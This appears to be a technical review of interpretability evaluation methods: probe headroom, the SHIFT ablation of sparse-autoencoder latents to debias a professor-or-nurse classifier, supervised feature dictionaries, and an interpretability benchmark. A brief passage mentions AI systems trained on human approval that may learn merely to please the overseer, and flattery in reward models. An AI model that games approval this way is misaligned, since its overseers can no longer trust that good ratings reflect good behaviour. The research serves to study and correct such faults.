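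Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways. The floor rises to the ceiling if the target stops depending on the hidden variable, and the ceiling falls to the floor if the input stops revealing that variable. Most of the loss here came from the second, since the ceiling fell by 0.35 and the floor rose by only 0.08.

Both cases can also arise with edits. B can rise to O because the model barely uses the spurious feature, as with the Gemma probe trained with a large batch size, and then there is little to fix. O can fall to B because the activations hold too little information about the intended task, in which case a different layer or a larger model might help. Karvonen and colleagues left product reviews out of their tests of Pythia-70M because probes on that model were poor at identifying the product category.

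The share can stay steady even when the network's predictions get worse. On the original data, the network's prediction error was 1.03 times that of a method that knows τ², and on the noisier data it was 2.08 times. Some of that increase is unavoidable because τ² is harder to infer from noisier data, but Garg did not calculate how much. The probe measures what information is in the activations, not whether the network uses it.

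The same experiment shows how much a weak upper reference can inflate the share. When Garg allowed only linear predictors, the estimated ceiling on the original data was 0.63 instead of 0.82. A linear probe that scored 0.60 then appeared to recover 95% of the headroom, but it would have recovered about 73% against the exact ceiling.

Raw scores can also differ widely when the shares of headroom are similar. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, and got 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the shares were close, at 0.57 and 0.52.

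Garg also revisited four well-known sets of claims about what language models represent and calculated floors without using any language model. The floors came from short strings of letters or words in the text, or from a record of who placed each disc in the board game Othello, ignoring later flips.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
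| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents where places are. This holds for places worldwide, but in New York City the spelling of a place's name predicts its location about as well as the probe does, perhaps because many names include a borough or a number. For Othello, the result depends on the labels. Linear probes recover almost all the headroom when the labels mark which discs belong to the player about to move, as Nanda and colleagues proposed.

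Marks and Tegmark's claim that models represent truth also holds up, at least where a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another. In the number-comparison datasets, wording alone predicts truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score there is little evidence that the model represents truth.

The user attributes come from work by Chen and colleagues, who probed a chatbot for what it had inferred about its user. Predicting these attributes from wording alone scores 92% to 98%. This high floor was to be expected, because language models, including the chatbot itself, had written the conversations to reveal the attributes. It leaves only 2 to 8 points of headroom, so differences of a few points produce shares from −1.17 to 0.27. Garg therefore compares the raw scores and concludes that they are not enough to determine whether the chatbot has a model of its user.

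Most of these shares are approximate. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for the claims about places, truth and users, so Garg set it to 1, which can only lower a positive share. A better text-based predictor would raise the floor and lower the share further.

The argument that makes Garg's ceiling an upper bound does not apply to edits. Unlike a probe, an edit uses information from outside the input, such as a researcher's judgement about which latents matter, and changes what the model computes, so no calculation on the input alone gives an upper bound for the edit's score.

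Garg's advice on reporting does apply to edits. Researchers should choose their references before they see the score, and publish the references and the raw score along with the share. Where no single floor is clearly right, Garg uses several, each with more information than the last. Researchers can likewise calculate S with the unedited model as the floor and again with the best baseline as the floor, since an edit may recover most of the headroom above the unedited model but very little of the headroom above the best baseline.

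## A full example: removing gender from an occupation classifier

The professor-or-nurse classifier has an unusually full set of references, which makes it a good example of how they work together. The editing method is SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks and colleagues designed for tasks where nobody can collect labelled examples that separate the intended feature from the spurious one. This can happen when the examples of each class come from different sources, or when people train an AI system on human approval, because behaving well and merely pleasing the overseer may predict the training reward equally well.

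### The edit, step by step

Marks and colleagues applied SHIFT to two language models, Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B. For each model they did the following:

1. They averaged the activations at one layer over all the words of a biography and trained a linear probe on the averages, using only the biased biographies (male professors and female nurses).
2. They searched for the SAE latents with the largest effect on the probe's predictions, and found 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
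3. They looked at the texts on which each latent was most active and the words it made more likely, then judged whether it had anything to do with profession. They judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant.
4. They set the irrelevant latents to zero.
5. In a second version of the edit, they also retrained the probe on the same biased biographies, using activations from the ablated model. The language model's own weights stayed fixed.
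6. They tested the result on the balanced set.

One of the Pythia latents activates on female-related words in women's biographies and makes "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. Another activates on "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it.

Step 2 needs a measure of effect. Let m be the probe's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label, and let a be how active a latent is. The latent's effect is

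m(with a set to 0) − m(unchanged)

Pythia had 16 SAEs with 32,768 latents each, so measuring this directly would take a separate run for each of more than half a million latents. Marks and colleagues instead estimated it from the slope of m with respect to a, averaged over ten points between zero and the latent's actual value and then multiplied by −a. They summed these estimates over the positions in each biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept only the latents above a threshold, so nobody reviewed the rest.

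For Pythia, Marks and colleagues chose layer 4, the next-to-last, because the probe did best there on held-out biased biographies. For Gemma, many layers did equally well on that measure, so they looked at the balanced set and chose layer 22, where the biased probe generalised worst. They say they did this to leave the most room for improvement, and that they never tuned SHIFT on the balanced set. The headroom on Gemma is therefore larger than a developer who picked a layer at random would typically face.

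### The references

Concept bottleneck probing is a more serious competitor than random ablation. Marks and colleagues took 20 words connected with the two professions, such as "triage", "clinic", "tenure" and "dissertation", and recorded the model's activations for each word, minus the average over all 20. They then measured each biography's similarity to each of these word vectors and trained a probe on those 20 numbers alone. This method requires no balanced labels and no SAE. Its users don't need to suspect that the classifier relies on gender, only to name what it should use.

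They also tried to run SHIFT on single neurons but gave up, because they could hardly interpret any of them. In a separate survey, people rated the 30 most influential latents for this task at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability and the 30 most influential neurons at 36.0. (The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might give different ratings.)

For the feature skyline, which is their same-edit skyline for latents, Marks and colleagues picked 55 of the 67 latents found in step 2, or 43 of the 46. For the neuron skyline, they used the balanced labels to pick 55 or 43 neurons and set them to their average values instead of zero.

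In Gemma, some latents are active mainly on the token that marks the start of every text. They can have large effects, but nobody could say what they represent, so Marks and colleagues left them out of both the edit and the feature skyline. This keeps the comparison fair, but the skyline therefore cannot show whether removing these latents would have helped.

### The scores

Each cell gives accuracy in percent, with the share of headroom recovered, S, in brackets.

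| | Pythia, average | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, average | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 61.9 (0) | 24.4 (0) | 67.7 (0) | 18.2 (0) |
| Random ablation | 61.8 (0.00) | 24.4 (0.00) | 67.3 (−0.01) | 18.0 (0.00) |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 (0.69) | 67.7 (0.64) | 90.2 (0.82) | 86.7 (0.91) |
| *SHIFT* | 88.5 (0.86) | 76.0 (0.76) | 76.0 (0.30) | 50.0 (0.42) |
| *SHIFT with retraining* | 93.1 (1.00) | 89.0 (0.96) | 95.0 (1.00) | 92.9 (1.00) |
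| Neuron skyline | 75.5 (0.44) | 41.5 (0.25) | 65.1 (−0.10) | 5.6 (−0.17) |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 (0.86) | 62.9 (0.57) | 80.8 (0.48) | 56.7 (0.51) |
| Task oracle | 93.0 (1) | 91.9 (1) | 95.0 (1) | 93.1 (1) |

With retraining, SHIFT recovers nearly all the headroom on both models by either measure. Without retraining, it does well on Pythia but poorly on Gemma, where concept bottleneck probing is 14 points more accurate. That comparison is a little unfair to SHIFT, because concept bottleneck probing trains a new probe. SHIFT with retraining is more accurate than concept bottleneck probing by 9.8 points on Pythia and 4.8 points on Gemma.

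The feature skyline splits the gap between SHIFT without retraining and the oracle into two parts, in percentage points:

| | Gap to oracle | Oracle minus skyline | Skyline minus SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia, worst group | 15.9 | 29.0 | −13.1 |
| Gemma, average | 19.0 | 14.2 | 4.8 |
| Gemma, worst group | 43.1 | 36.4 | 6.7 |

### What the skylines revealed

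Choosing latents with balanced labels did not improve average accuracy over SHIFT on Pythia, but improved it by 4.8 points on Gemma. Marks and colleagues conclude that SHIFT finds the best or nearly the best latents to remove.

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the human and skyline selections came from the same short list. On Pythia, each selection left out only 12 of the 67 latents, so at least 43 of the 55 removed latents must be the same in both. On Gemma, each left out 3 of 46, so at least 40 of the 43 are the same. Comparing the two therefore tests little more than the choice of which few latents to keep. A better check would be to remove 55 of the 67 at random. The random baseline in the table had almost no effect, which suggests that Marks and colleagues drew it from the whole dictionary, where most latents don't matter to the probe. Step 2, which is automatic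 and uses only the biased labels, may account for much of the result.

Ablating neurons worked badly even with the labels. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help to predict profession, so removing them makes the classifier worse at predicting profession. This is an advantage for SAEs, although ablating equal numbers of neurons and latents doesn't make the two edits equally large. In a separate test on grammar, Marks and colleagues needed about 50,000 neurons to account for half of Gemma's performance but only about 500 latents and SAE error terms to account for most of it, so 43 neurons may be too few.

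The most useful result is on Gemma, where 14.2 of the 19 missing points remain even when labels guide the choice of latents. A better choice of latents would therefore not have closed most of the gap, but retraining the probe closed all of it.

The published scores contain enough information to see what went wrong. Marks and colleagues also report how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. Let P be the accuracy for profession and G this accuracy for gender, both in percent. Call male professors and female nurses the matching half of the test set. Gender and profession point to the same answer there and to opposite answers in the other half, so

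accuracy on the matching half = P + G − 50

accuracy on the other half = P − G + 50

| | Pythia, matching half | Pythia, other half | Gemma, matching half | Gemma, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.3 | 24.5 | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| SHIFT | 92.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.1 | 91.1 | 97.4 | 92.6 |
| Feature skyline | 92.8 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 77.1 |
| Task oracle | 92.4 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 94.4 |

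On Gemma, the ablation nearly removed the gender bias, reducing the gap between the two halves from 64 points to 3. But it also lowered accuracy by 22 points on the biographies that the classifier used to get right.

The worst-group score, 50.0%, shows where those errors are. The group with that score must be in the other half (male nurses and female professors), because in the matching half its partner would have to score 105% to give an average of 77.5%. The other group in that half scored about 99%, so the classifier was predicting one profession far too often. This is probably because the removed latents had been adding a fairly steady push towards the other profession, and without it the probe's old cut-off was in the wrong place.

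If so, part of the 14.2 points comes from a fault in the probe, which was trained before the ablation, rather than from a limit on what ablation can do to the activations. Moving the cut-off might recover much of that part with almost no extra work. Marks and colleagues don't report trying this, and retraining changes the cut-off along with all the other weights, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cut-off.

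The same table shows that a little of the bias remains even when S is 1.00. The retrained classifiers match the oracles' average accuracy, but they are still 4 to 5 points more accurate on the matching half than on the other half. The Gemma oracle is only about a point more accurate on the matching half, and the Pythia oracle is slightly more accurate on the other half.

### When a skyline scores too low

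Two skyline results look wrong at first. On Pythia, the feature skyline scored 62.9% on the worst group, below the 76.0% for the human choices. On Gemma, the neuron skyline scored 5.6% on the worst group, below the 18.2% for the unedited model.

Neither skyline is an upper bound, because Marks and colleagues ranked the components one at a time. The best 55 latents to remove individually may not be the best 55 to remove together. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, the Alignment Forum post that tested word deletion, shows how much the effects overlap. It splits the 55 Pythia latents into 10 at the embedding, where the model looks up each word before taking context into account, and 45 at later stages.

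| Latents removed | Average accuracy | Gain | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at the embedding | 85.6% | 23.7 points | 72.3% |
| 45 at later stages | 84% | 22.1 points | 58.5% |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 26.6 points | 76.0% |

If the effects added up, removing all 55 would have gained almost 46 points. The effects overlap because later latents get much of their information about gender from the embedding. Scoring each latent separately counts the same information several times, so a ranking based on those scores can fill its quota with redundant latents.

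The ranking also took account only of the effect on gender, so nothing protected a latent that helped with profession too.

The Pythia result may have a simpler explanation. The skyline's worst-group score of 62.9% is inconsistent with its other two scores, which imply an average of 84.2% over male nurses and female professors. With that average, neither group could have scored below 68.4%, even if the other scored 100%. The 62.9% may come from a different run or a different sample of biographies, or it may be an error. The true value could be anywhere from 68.4% to 84.2%, so it isn't certain that people beat the skyline.

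The neuron result on Gemma has no such problem. The classifier became more dependent on gender after the ablation, with its accuracy for gender rising from 81.9% to 84.3%. One would expect this if the 43 neurons also carried information about profession, so that the classifier relied more on gender without them. Estimating each neuron's effect from slopes, with all the others unchanged, does not reveal this.

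Later work suggests that the feature skyline also underestimated what ablation can achieve. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained Pythia's SAEs further on 8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text retrieved for its similarity to five of the biographies. They ranked latents by their effect on gender, as in the feature skyline, but tried removing from 1 to 200 of them and chose the number that worked best on a development set. Without retraining the probe, they reached 90.2% on average and 88.5% on the worst group.

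Muhamed and colleagues present this as a gain of 12.5 points in worst-group accuracy over ordinary SAEs. But their scores for ordinary SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues got when people chose the latents, so some of the gain may come from using labels to choose latents and tuning how many to choose. Their other scores also imply a worst-group accuracy of at most 86.8%, slightly below the 88.5% they report.

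A better dictionary can also raise the score. Karvonen and colleagues got 88% with the 16 original SAEs and 90% with a single SAE of a newer type, TopK, which keeps only the most active latents on each input. This narrows the gap between ablation and the oracle from about 4.5 points to about 3. How much of the gap this kind of edit cannot close therefore depends on which SAEs the researchers use.

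### A rerun on larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B and added Gemma-2-9B. They compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso, which replaces the search in step 2. It trains a linear classifier directly on the latents at one layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. People then look through the latents with the largest weights and remove those related to gender. Their accuracies give these shares of headroom recovered:

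| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| SHIFT | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| CircuitLasso | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 1.00 | 1.05 |

In the rerun, ablation alone again left most of the gap on both Gemma models, and retraining again closed it. The exact numbers were less stable. On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT recovered 0.30 of the headroom in the original experiment and 0.13 in the rerun, in which Yin and colleagues selected 65 latents instead of 43.

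Some of the retrained edits score above the oracle. CircuitLasso with retraining reached 96.9% on Gemma-2-9B, where the oracle got 95.7%, and 94.2% on Pythia, where the oracle got 93.0%. The oracle is therefore not an upper bound, although Yin and colleagues call it a "non-comparable upper bound". Their oracle score for Pythia comes from Marks and colleagues, whose probe took ordinary activations as input. CircuitLasso's classifier takes SAE latents as input, so the probe and the classifier differ in their inputs as well as their labels.

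The concept bottleneck result matters more than the scores above 1. On the largest model, a probe on similarities to 20 keywords scored only one point below the oracle. That leaves almost no room for an edit to outperform the probe, even though the oracle is 25 points above the unedited model.

### Deleting the words instead

A more basic objection, from the Alignment Forum post, is that the task is too easy to test a method like SHIFT, because a few individual words carry most of the information about gender. The embedding results above support this. Ten latents that can respond only to single words did better than the 45 that could use context, by a large margin for the worst group. In a similar test, Karvonen and colleagues got 86% by ablating only embedding latents and 84% by ablating only latents in later layers.

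If removing latents for "she" and "her" is enough, removing the words themselves should be too. The post's word-deletion baseline removes pronouns, possessives and gendered titles, and needs no SAE, circuit or human judgement about latents. At layer 1 of Pythia, it reaches 93.7% accuracy on average and 89.2% on the worst group. Both figures are level with SHIFT with retraining, and the average also matches the oracle's.

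The strength of this evidence depends on the layer. At layer 4, word deletion is 6.6 points behind SHIFT with retraining, which is the right comparison because both involve training a probe on edited data. So with the layer held fixed, SHIFT removed something that the deletions missed. This might include clues like "Alison" and "the mother of two", which remain in one of the post's sample biographies, of a nurse, after its pronouns are deleted. Deleting a longer list of words, including the first names that De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted, might have worked better at layer 4.

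However, a developer could use layer 1 instead of layer 4 if they could tell, without balanced labels, that it works better after word deletion. The post gives no reason for choosing layer 1. If it was chosen for its score on the balanced biographies, the choice used privileged information, and the baseline is partly a skyline.

The post also reports that the task hardly needs a language model. In another model, probes trained directly on averaged embeddings, which contain no information about word order or context, worked well. Word deletion beat the oracle in this setup (92.7% against 89%), so an edit tested there could have an S well above 1 and still be no better than deleting pronouns.

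None of this makes SHIFT a bad method, as the post acknowledges. The post calls for tests on features that a model has to work out from context and that no list of words can capture. It suggests using SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception, or to remove the preference for flattery from a reward model, which scores answers during training.

### Marks's reply

Marks agreed with the main criticism in a comment under the post, accepting that a simple method with the same resources can match SHIFT on this task. Marks also distinguished between two things that such an experiment can establish.

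One question is whether the method works as intended. It could have failed if ablation had left enough traces of gender in the activations for the retrained probe to find them and become biased again. That didn't happen, and word deletion doesn't change this result.

The other is whether the method does better than alternatives. Marks accepts that the word-deletion result refutes the claim, and adds that people often underrate this kind of evidence.

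Deleting gendered words works on these biographies but may not work on other tasks, and Marks is unconvinced that SHIFT would still work where word deletion fails. SHIFT may have worked here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail on those tasks too. Some results count against this explanation, such as the 84% from latents beyond the embedding and the Gemma experiment, which used no embedding latents. Marks calls them "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally. Even a latent in a late layer may do little more than pass on the word "she".

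Marks suggests comparing SHIFT with word deletion on other tasks, perhaps the product reviews that Karvonen and colleagues used in their automated version of the test. The two concepts in those reviews are the type of product and whether the reviewer liked it. Word deletion should be harder there because no short list of words covers every way of praising or criticising a product.

The reply also mentions that people reading through the latents might notice a cue nobody had named, an advantage no accuracy score can show. The experiment doesn't test this, because the researchers built in the gender bias themselves. A fair test would hide the spurious feature from the people judging the latents and count how often they find it. Concept bottleneck probing would also be a competitor in that test, because it can suppress a cue nobody has noticed, although it wouldn't identify the cue.

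Measuring from the best baseline instead of the unedited model shows how much of SHIFT's success needed interpretability. At layer 4 of Pythia, word deletion leaves 6.5 points of headroom. SHIFT recovers 0.31 of that headroom without retraining and 1.02 with retraining, so the latents were useful at that layer. If the baseline may use layer 1, it is already 0.7 points above the layer 4 oracle, which leaves nothing to recover. The edit's score and its share of the headroom above the unedited model are the same in both cases. Closeness to the oracle therefore shows that balanced labels would have added little to the edit's score, but not that anyone needed to look inside the model.

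## Judging feature dictionaries against features built from labels

The feature skyline for SHIFT used labels only to choose among an SAE's existing latents, so it did not show how much a better dictionary would have helped. Researchers can test the dictionary itself by building a second one from labels and making the same edits with both. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda did this for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the indirect object identification task.

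The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Makelov and colleagues describe each prompt by three attributes:

- IO, the indirect object, is the name that appears once (Mary).
- S, the subject, is the repeated name (John).
- Pos is the order in which the two names first appear.

They chose this task because Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out how GPT-2 Small does it. The model relies on attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect which name is repeated and where it appears. Others turn this into a signal to ignore that name, and a last group copies the remaining name into the answer. Makelov and colleagues edited the activations of these groups of heads.

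### Averages as features

A supervised feature dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute. For Mary as the indirect object, the vector is the average activation over prompts where IO is Mary, minus the average over all prompts:

u(IO = Mary) = E[a | IO = Mary] − E[a]

The dictionary then approximates any activation a by a sum:

a ≈ E[a] + u(IO) + u(S) + u(Pos)

This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, except that each feature is simply on or off instead of having a variable strength. To change Mary to Anna, a researcher subtracts one feature and adds another:

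a_new = a − u(IO = Mary) + u(IO = Anna)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose an activation has only three entries and the average over all prompts is (1, 2, 2).

| Prompts averaged | Average activation | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| IO is Mary | (4, 2, 2) | (3, 0, 0) |
| S is John | (1, 4, 2) | (0, 2, 0) |
| IO comes first | (1, 2, 3) | (0, 0, 1) |

For the prompt about Mary and John, the reconstruction is (1, 2, 2) + (3, 0, 0) + (0, 2, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (4, 4, 3). Suppose the real activation is (4.2, 3.9, 3.1). If IO is always Mary or Anna, equally often, their features must sum to zero, so Anna's is (−3, 0, 0). Changing Mary to Anna subtracts Mary's feature and adds Anna's, which gives (−1.8, 3.9, 3.1). This edit leaves the information about John and the word order unchanged, and keeps the small remainder that the dictionary failed to reproduce.

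Simple averages work here because the attributes vary independently. If Mary usually appeared with John, the average for Mary would contain part of the feature for John. Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the features together by least squares in such cases. Least squares would still fail on SHIFT's biased biographies, because profession and gender are perfectly correlated in that data.

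Including an irrelevant attribute does little harm. If no linear classifier can predict an attribute from the activations better than chance, the average activation is the same for every value of the attribute, and the attribute's features shrink to zero as the data grows. The theorem that guarantees these equal averages also underlies LEACE, the erasure method described earlier.

### Can the model run on the reconstruction?

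Makelov and colleagues tested supervised dictionaries and SAEs on reconstruction, control and interpretability. The reconstruction test uses the logit difference, D, which is the log-probability of the right name minus that of the repeated name. D averages about 3.3 for the unmodified model.

For sufficiency, they replace the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and divide the resulting D by 3.3. For necessity, they remove the reconstruction and leave only the average activation plus whatever the dictionary missed. If the dictionary missed nothing important, this should hurt the model as much as replacing the activations with their average:

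necessity = 1 − |D(removed) − D(average)| / |D(unmodified) − D(average)|

Suppose D falls from 3.3 to 0.3 when the average replaces the activations, but only to 0.9 when the reconstruction is removed. The score is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8, which is below 1 because the part the dictionary missed still helps the model.

Both scores measure the dictionary as a whole, so a dictionary that thoroughly mixes the three attributes could still do well on them. Ordinary SAEs trained on the task's own prompts scored well on both but were poor at changing one attribute at a time.

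### Can it change one attribute and nothing else?

An SAE has no latent marked "IO is Mary", and the name may be spread over several latents. Makelov and colleagues therefore let a search procedure choose. It takes the original prompt and a counterfactual prompt that differs only in the attribute to be changed. It may remove latents active on the original and add latents active on the counterfactual, up to k changes in all, and it picks those that bring the activation closest to the counterfactual activation. (Finding the very best set is computationally intractable, so the search is greedy.)

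They then run the model and check whether it predicts the same next word as it does with the real counterfactual activation pasted in. Edit accuracy is the proportion of matches. The counterfactual activation is the task oracle, and the supervised dictionary is the same-edit skyline. With k = 2, the SAE edit is allowed one removal and one addition, the same as the supervised edit.

But the SAE has an advantage in this comparison, because its search uses the counterfactual activation for every test prompt, whereas the supervised edit uses the same two vectors every time it changes Mary to Anna. So a high score doesn't show that a researcher could find the right latents unaided.

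A second version of the test reduces this advantage by selecting latents by how well their activity matches the attribute value across the dataset. It still takes the added latents and their strengths from the counterfactual prompt.

### Why the size of the edit matters

An edit can also succeed by throwing out the whole activation and putting in the one for the target prompt. That would require no separation of the attributes at all. Makelov and colleagues detect this by giving each latent a weight, which is its share of the reconstruction. With f for a latent's strength, v for its direction, â for the reconstruction and b for the constant, the weight is

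(f v) · (â − b) / ‖â − b‖²

The latents' contributions add up to â − b, so the weights add up to 1. The edit magnitude is the total weight of the latents removed.

In the invented example, â − b is (3, 2, 1), whose squared length is 14. The weights are 9/14 for Mary, 4/14 for John and 1/14 for the order, so the supervised edit has a magnitude of 0.64. An SAE could instead have a separate latent for every combination of IO, S and Pos. It would represent the same prompt with a single latent, (3, 2, 1), and the edit would replace this with (−3, 2, 1), the latent for Anna, John and the same order. The result is again (−1.8, 3.9, 3.1). The two dictionaries have the same edit accuracy and change the same number of latents, but the SAE's edit has a magnitude of 1.

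The combination dictionary is of little use for changing only the name, because choosing the right replacement requires knowing everything else about the prompt. It would also need 92,880 latents to cover the 216 names Makelov and colleagues used, compared with 434 supervised features.

Real SAEs came close to this failure. In the first version of the work, edits made with SAEs trained on general text often needed 32 or more changes to have a clear effect, and these edits often removed nearly all of the weight.

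Makelov and colleagues added a control for a different worry, that a search over many latents might succeed with almost any set of directions. They trained SAEs whose directions stayed frozen at their random starting values while the rest of the network learned. These did much worse than SAEs trained normally on the task's prompts, so the learned directions matter. But they did about as well as the SAEs trained on general text, which suggests that the directions in those SAEs were hardly more useful for this task than random ones. (The frozen SAEs had the benefit of training on the task's prompts, so the comparison flatters them a little.)

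### Can people tell what the latents mean?

For the interpretability test, Makelov and colleagues compare the prompts on which a latent is active with the prompts that have some property, such as "IO is Mary". Precision is the fraction of the active prompts that have the property, and recall is the fraction of prompts with the property on which the latent is active. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

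Suppose a latent is active on 40 prompts, and 30 of them are among the 50 prompts where IO is Mary. The latent has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.67. Makelov and colleagues generally required an F1 of at least 0.8. They also allowed combined properties, such as "IO is Mary and comes first" or "IO is one of these ten names".

The supervised dictionary cannot serve as a reference here because each of its features scores exactly 1 by definition. The researchers instead checked whether the features explain how the heads work. When they split each head's attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, most pairs contributed almost nothing, and the few that mattered were largely those that Wang and colleagues' account predicts.

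Many SAE latents passed the F1 threshold, including some in the SAEs trained on general text, even though those SAEs were very bad at control. Finding interpretable latents is therefore weak evidence that an edit will work.

The supervised features also helped explain why SAEs miss some features. One attention head represents both IO and S, with slightly larger features for IO. Across a wide range of training settings, SAEs found a reasonably matching latent (F1 of at least 0.5) for up to 85% of the IO names but at most 10% of the S names. When Makelov and colleagues used the supervised features to shrink the IO part of the activations, SAEs trained on the modified activations found more S names. An SAE's reconstruction error would not have revealed the size difference as a cause.

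### How the verdict changed

In their May 2024 preprint, Makelov and colleagues concluded that SAEs fell short of the skyline. In every case, the supervised edits agreed with the counterfactual activation more than 80% of the time. Edits using ordinary SAEs trained on the task could change Pos and, to a small extent, IO, but they required changing more latents. SAEs trained on general text did worse.

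The results for S were hard to interpret because the unedited model often already made the same prediction as it did with the counterfactual activation, so an edit could hardly improve on making no change.

The version published at ICLR in 2025 is more favourable to SAEs. Makelov and colleagues added two newer types: gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and top-k SAEs, which also scored slightly higher on the biographies. When trained on the task's prompts, both types were competitive with the supervised dictionary, especially the top-k SAEs and especially when the search could use any latent. Ordinary SAEs trained on the same prompts were still markedly worse, and those trained on general text were even worse.

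The method of building the skyline had not changed, so the better result came from the SAEs. Being able to tell this is the main advantage of a fixed skyline. The supervised edits had already shown in May 2024 that the activations allowed this kind of control, though a sceptic could still have argued that no dictionary learned without labels would ever give it. The newer SAEs later came close to matching the supervised edits.

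It is less clear how much progress this represents. The top-k SAEs in the control test had three active latents per activation, a number the researchers picked partly to match the three features of the skyline. They had also put more effort into choosing SAEs that were good for control. These choices, along with training on the task's own prompts, gave the SAEs a lot of help they would not have on an unfamiliar task. Once researchers tune methods towards a fixed skyline, some of the improvement may be specific to that test.

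Two smaller experiments in the same paper gave mixed results. One used prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1714 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. When two latents of an ordinary SAE trained on the task were swapped, the model's output matched the counterfactual prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. The swap therefore recovered 0.84 of the headroom.

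The other used a tiny model trained on children's stories, with prompts about a child who loves an animal and a sport. The supervised edit made the model favour the new animal over the other animals 73% of the time, close to the 77.1% achieved with the counterfactual activation. Here the SAEs were top-k SAEs but were trained on the model's general training data, and even changing eight latents did not match the supervised edit. The favourable 2025 result therefore applies to SAEs trained on the task, which are not the kind most researchers download and use.

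### Larger models

This method needs a task whose inner workings somebody has already mapped, as well as a separate SAE for every part of the model under test. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, automated the mapping and did away with most of the SAEs:

1. For each attribute, they take 250 pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute.
2. They estimate from slopes how much each connection between attention heads contributes to the change in output, and keep the connections that matter most.
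3. They build supervised features at those places from 10,000 prompts.
4. They take an SAE trained on the model's main stream of activations, to which every head adds its output, and use the latents that point in a similar direction to a head's output to reconstruct that output.

On the task with Mary and John, the supervised features for GPT-2 Small scored above 0.95 for sufficiency and necessity, and the edits succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two publicly available SAEs did much worse. Changing 16 of their latents to alter the repeated name or the order of the names barely affected the model's predictions.

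Venhoff and colleagues then used a task in which GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B had to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The supervised edits succeeded more than 80% of the time on each model. On Gemma, in the group of connections where the SAEs did best, 16 changes raised success from 0% to between 40% and 50%. That is at most about 0.6 of the improvement the supervised edits achieved by swapping a single feature. A larger dictionary helped, since with only two changes the larger of the two Gemma SAEs succeeded 25% of the time, compared with about 5% for the smaller one.

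Some of the shortfall may come from step 4, where Venhoff and colleagues used the SAEs on one component at a time, although the SAEs had been trained to reconstruct the sum of many components. They note that their results for GPT-2 Small resemble earlier ones from SAEs trained on each component. This is reassuring, but it covers only one model and one task.

### SAEs and label-trained methods on one leaderboard

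*MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which puts feature dictionaries and features built from labels in the same ranking. The benchmark covers four tasks and five models. One of its two tracks compares methods for splitting an activation into features and matching those features to a variable the model uses, such as which name comes first.

Distributed alignment search, the main method trained on labels, did best in this track. It learns from pairs of prompts which directions to copy from one run of the model into another, so that the output changes as it would if only the chosen variable had changed. SAE latents did no better than neurons, the plain entries of the activation vector.

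This result is worse for SAEs than the one on the biographies, where ablating latents worked better than ablating neurons, although that test may have removed too few neurons. An SAE that beats neurons has achieved something even if it trails a label-trained method, but the SAEs did not beat neurons on this benchmark.

The label-trained score was soon beaten as well. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the entries to a community competition on the benchmark. One team made significant gains in this track with two methods that project activations into a few dimensions and use non-linear functions. Distributed alignment search uses only linear directions, so the new methods had a wider set of actions. The leaderboard remains open, so anyone who quotes an SAE's distance from the top should say which entry was at the top and when.

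### Are the attributes the model's own?

All of these skylines depend on attributes that people chose. Makelov and colleagues note that if GPT-2 Small represents the sentence in some other way, an SAE might find the model's real features and score lower as a result.

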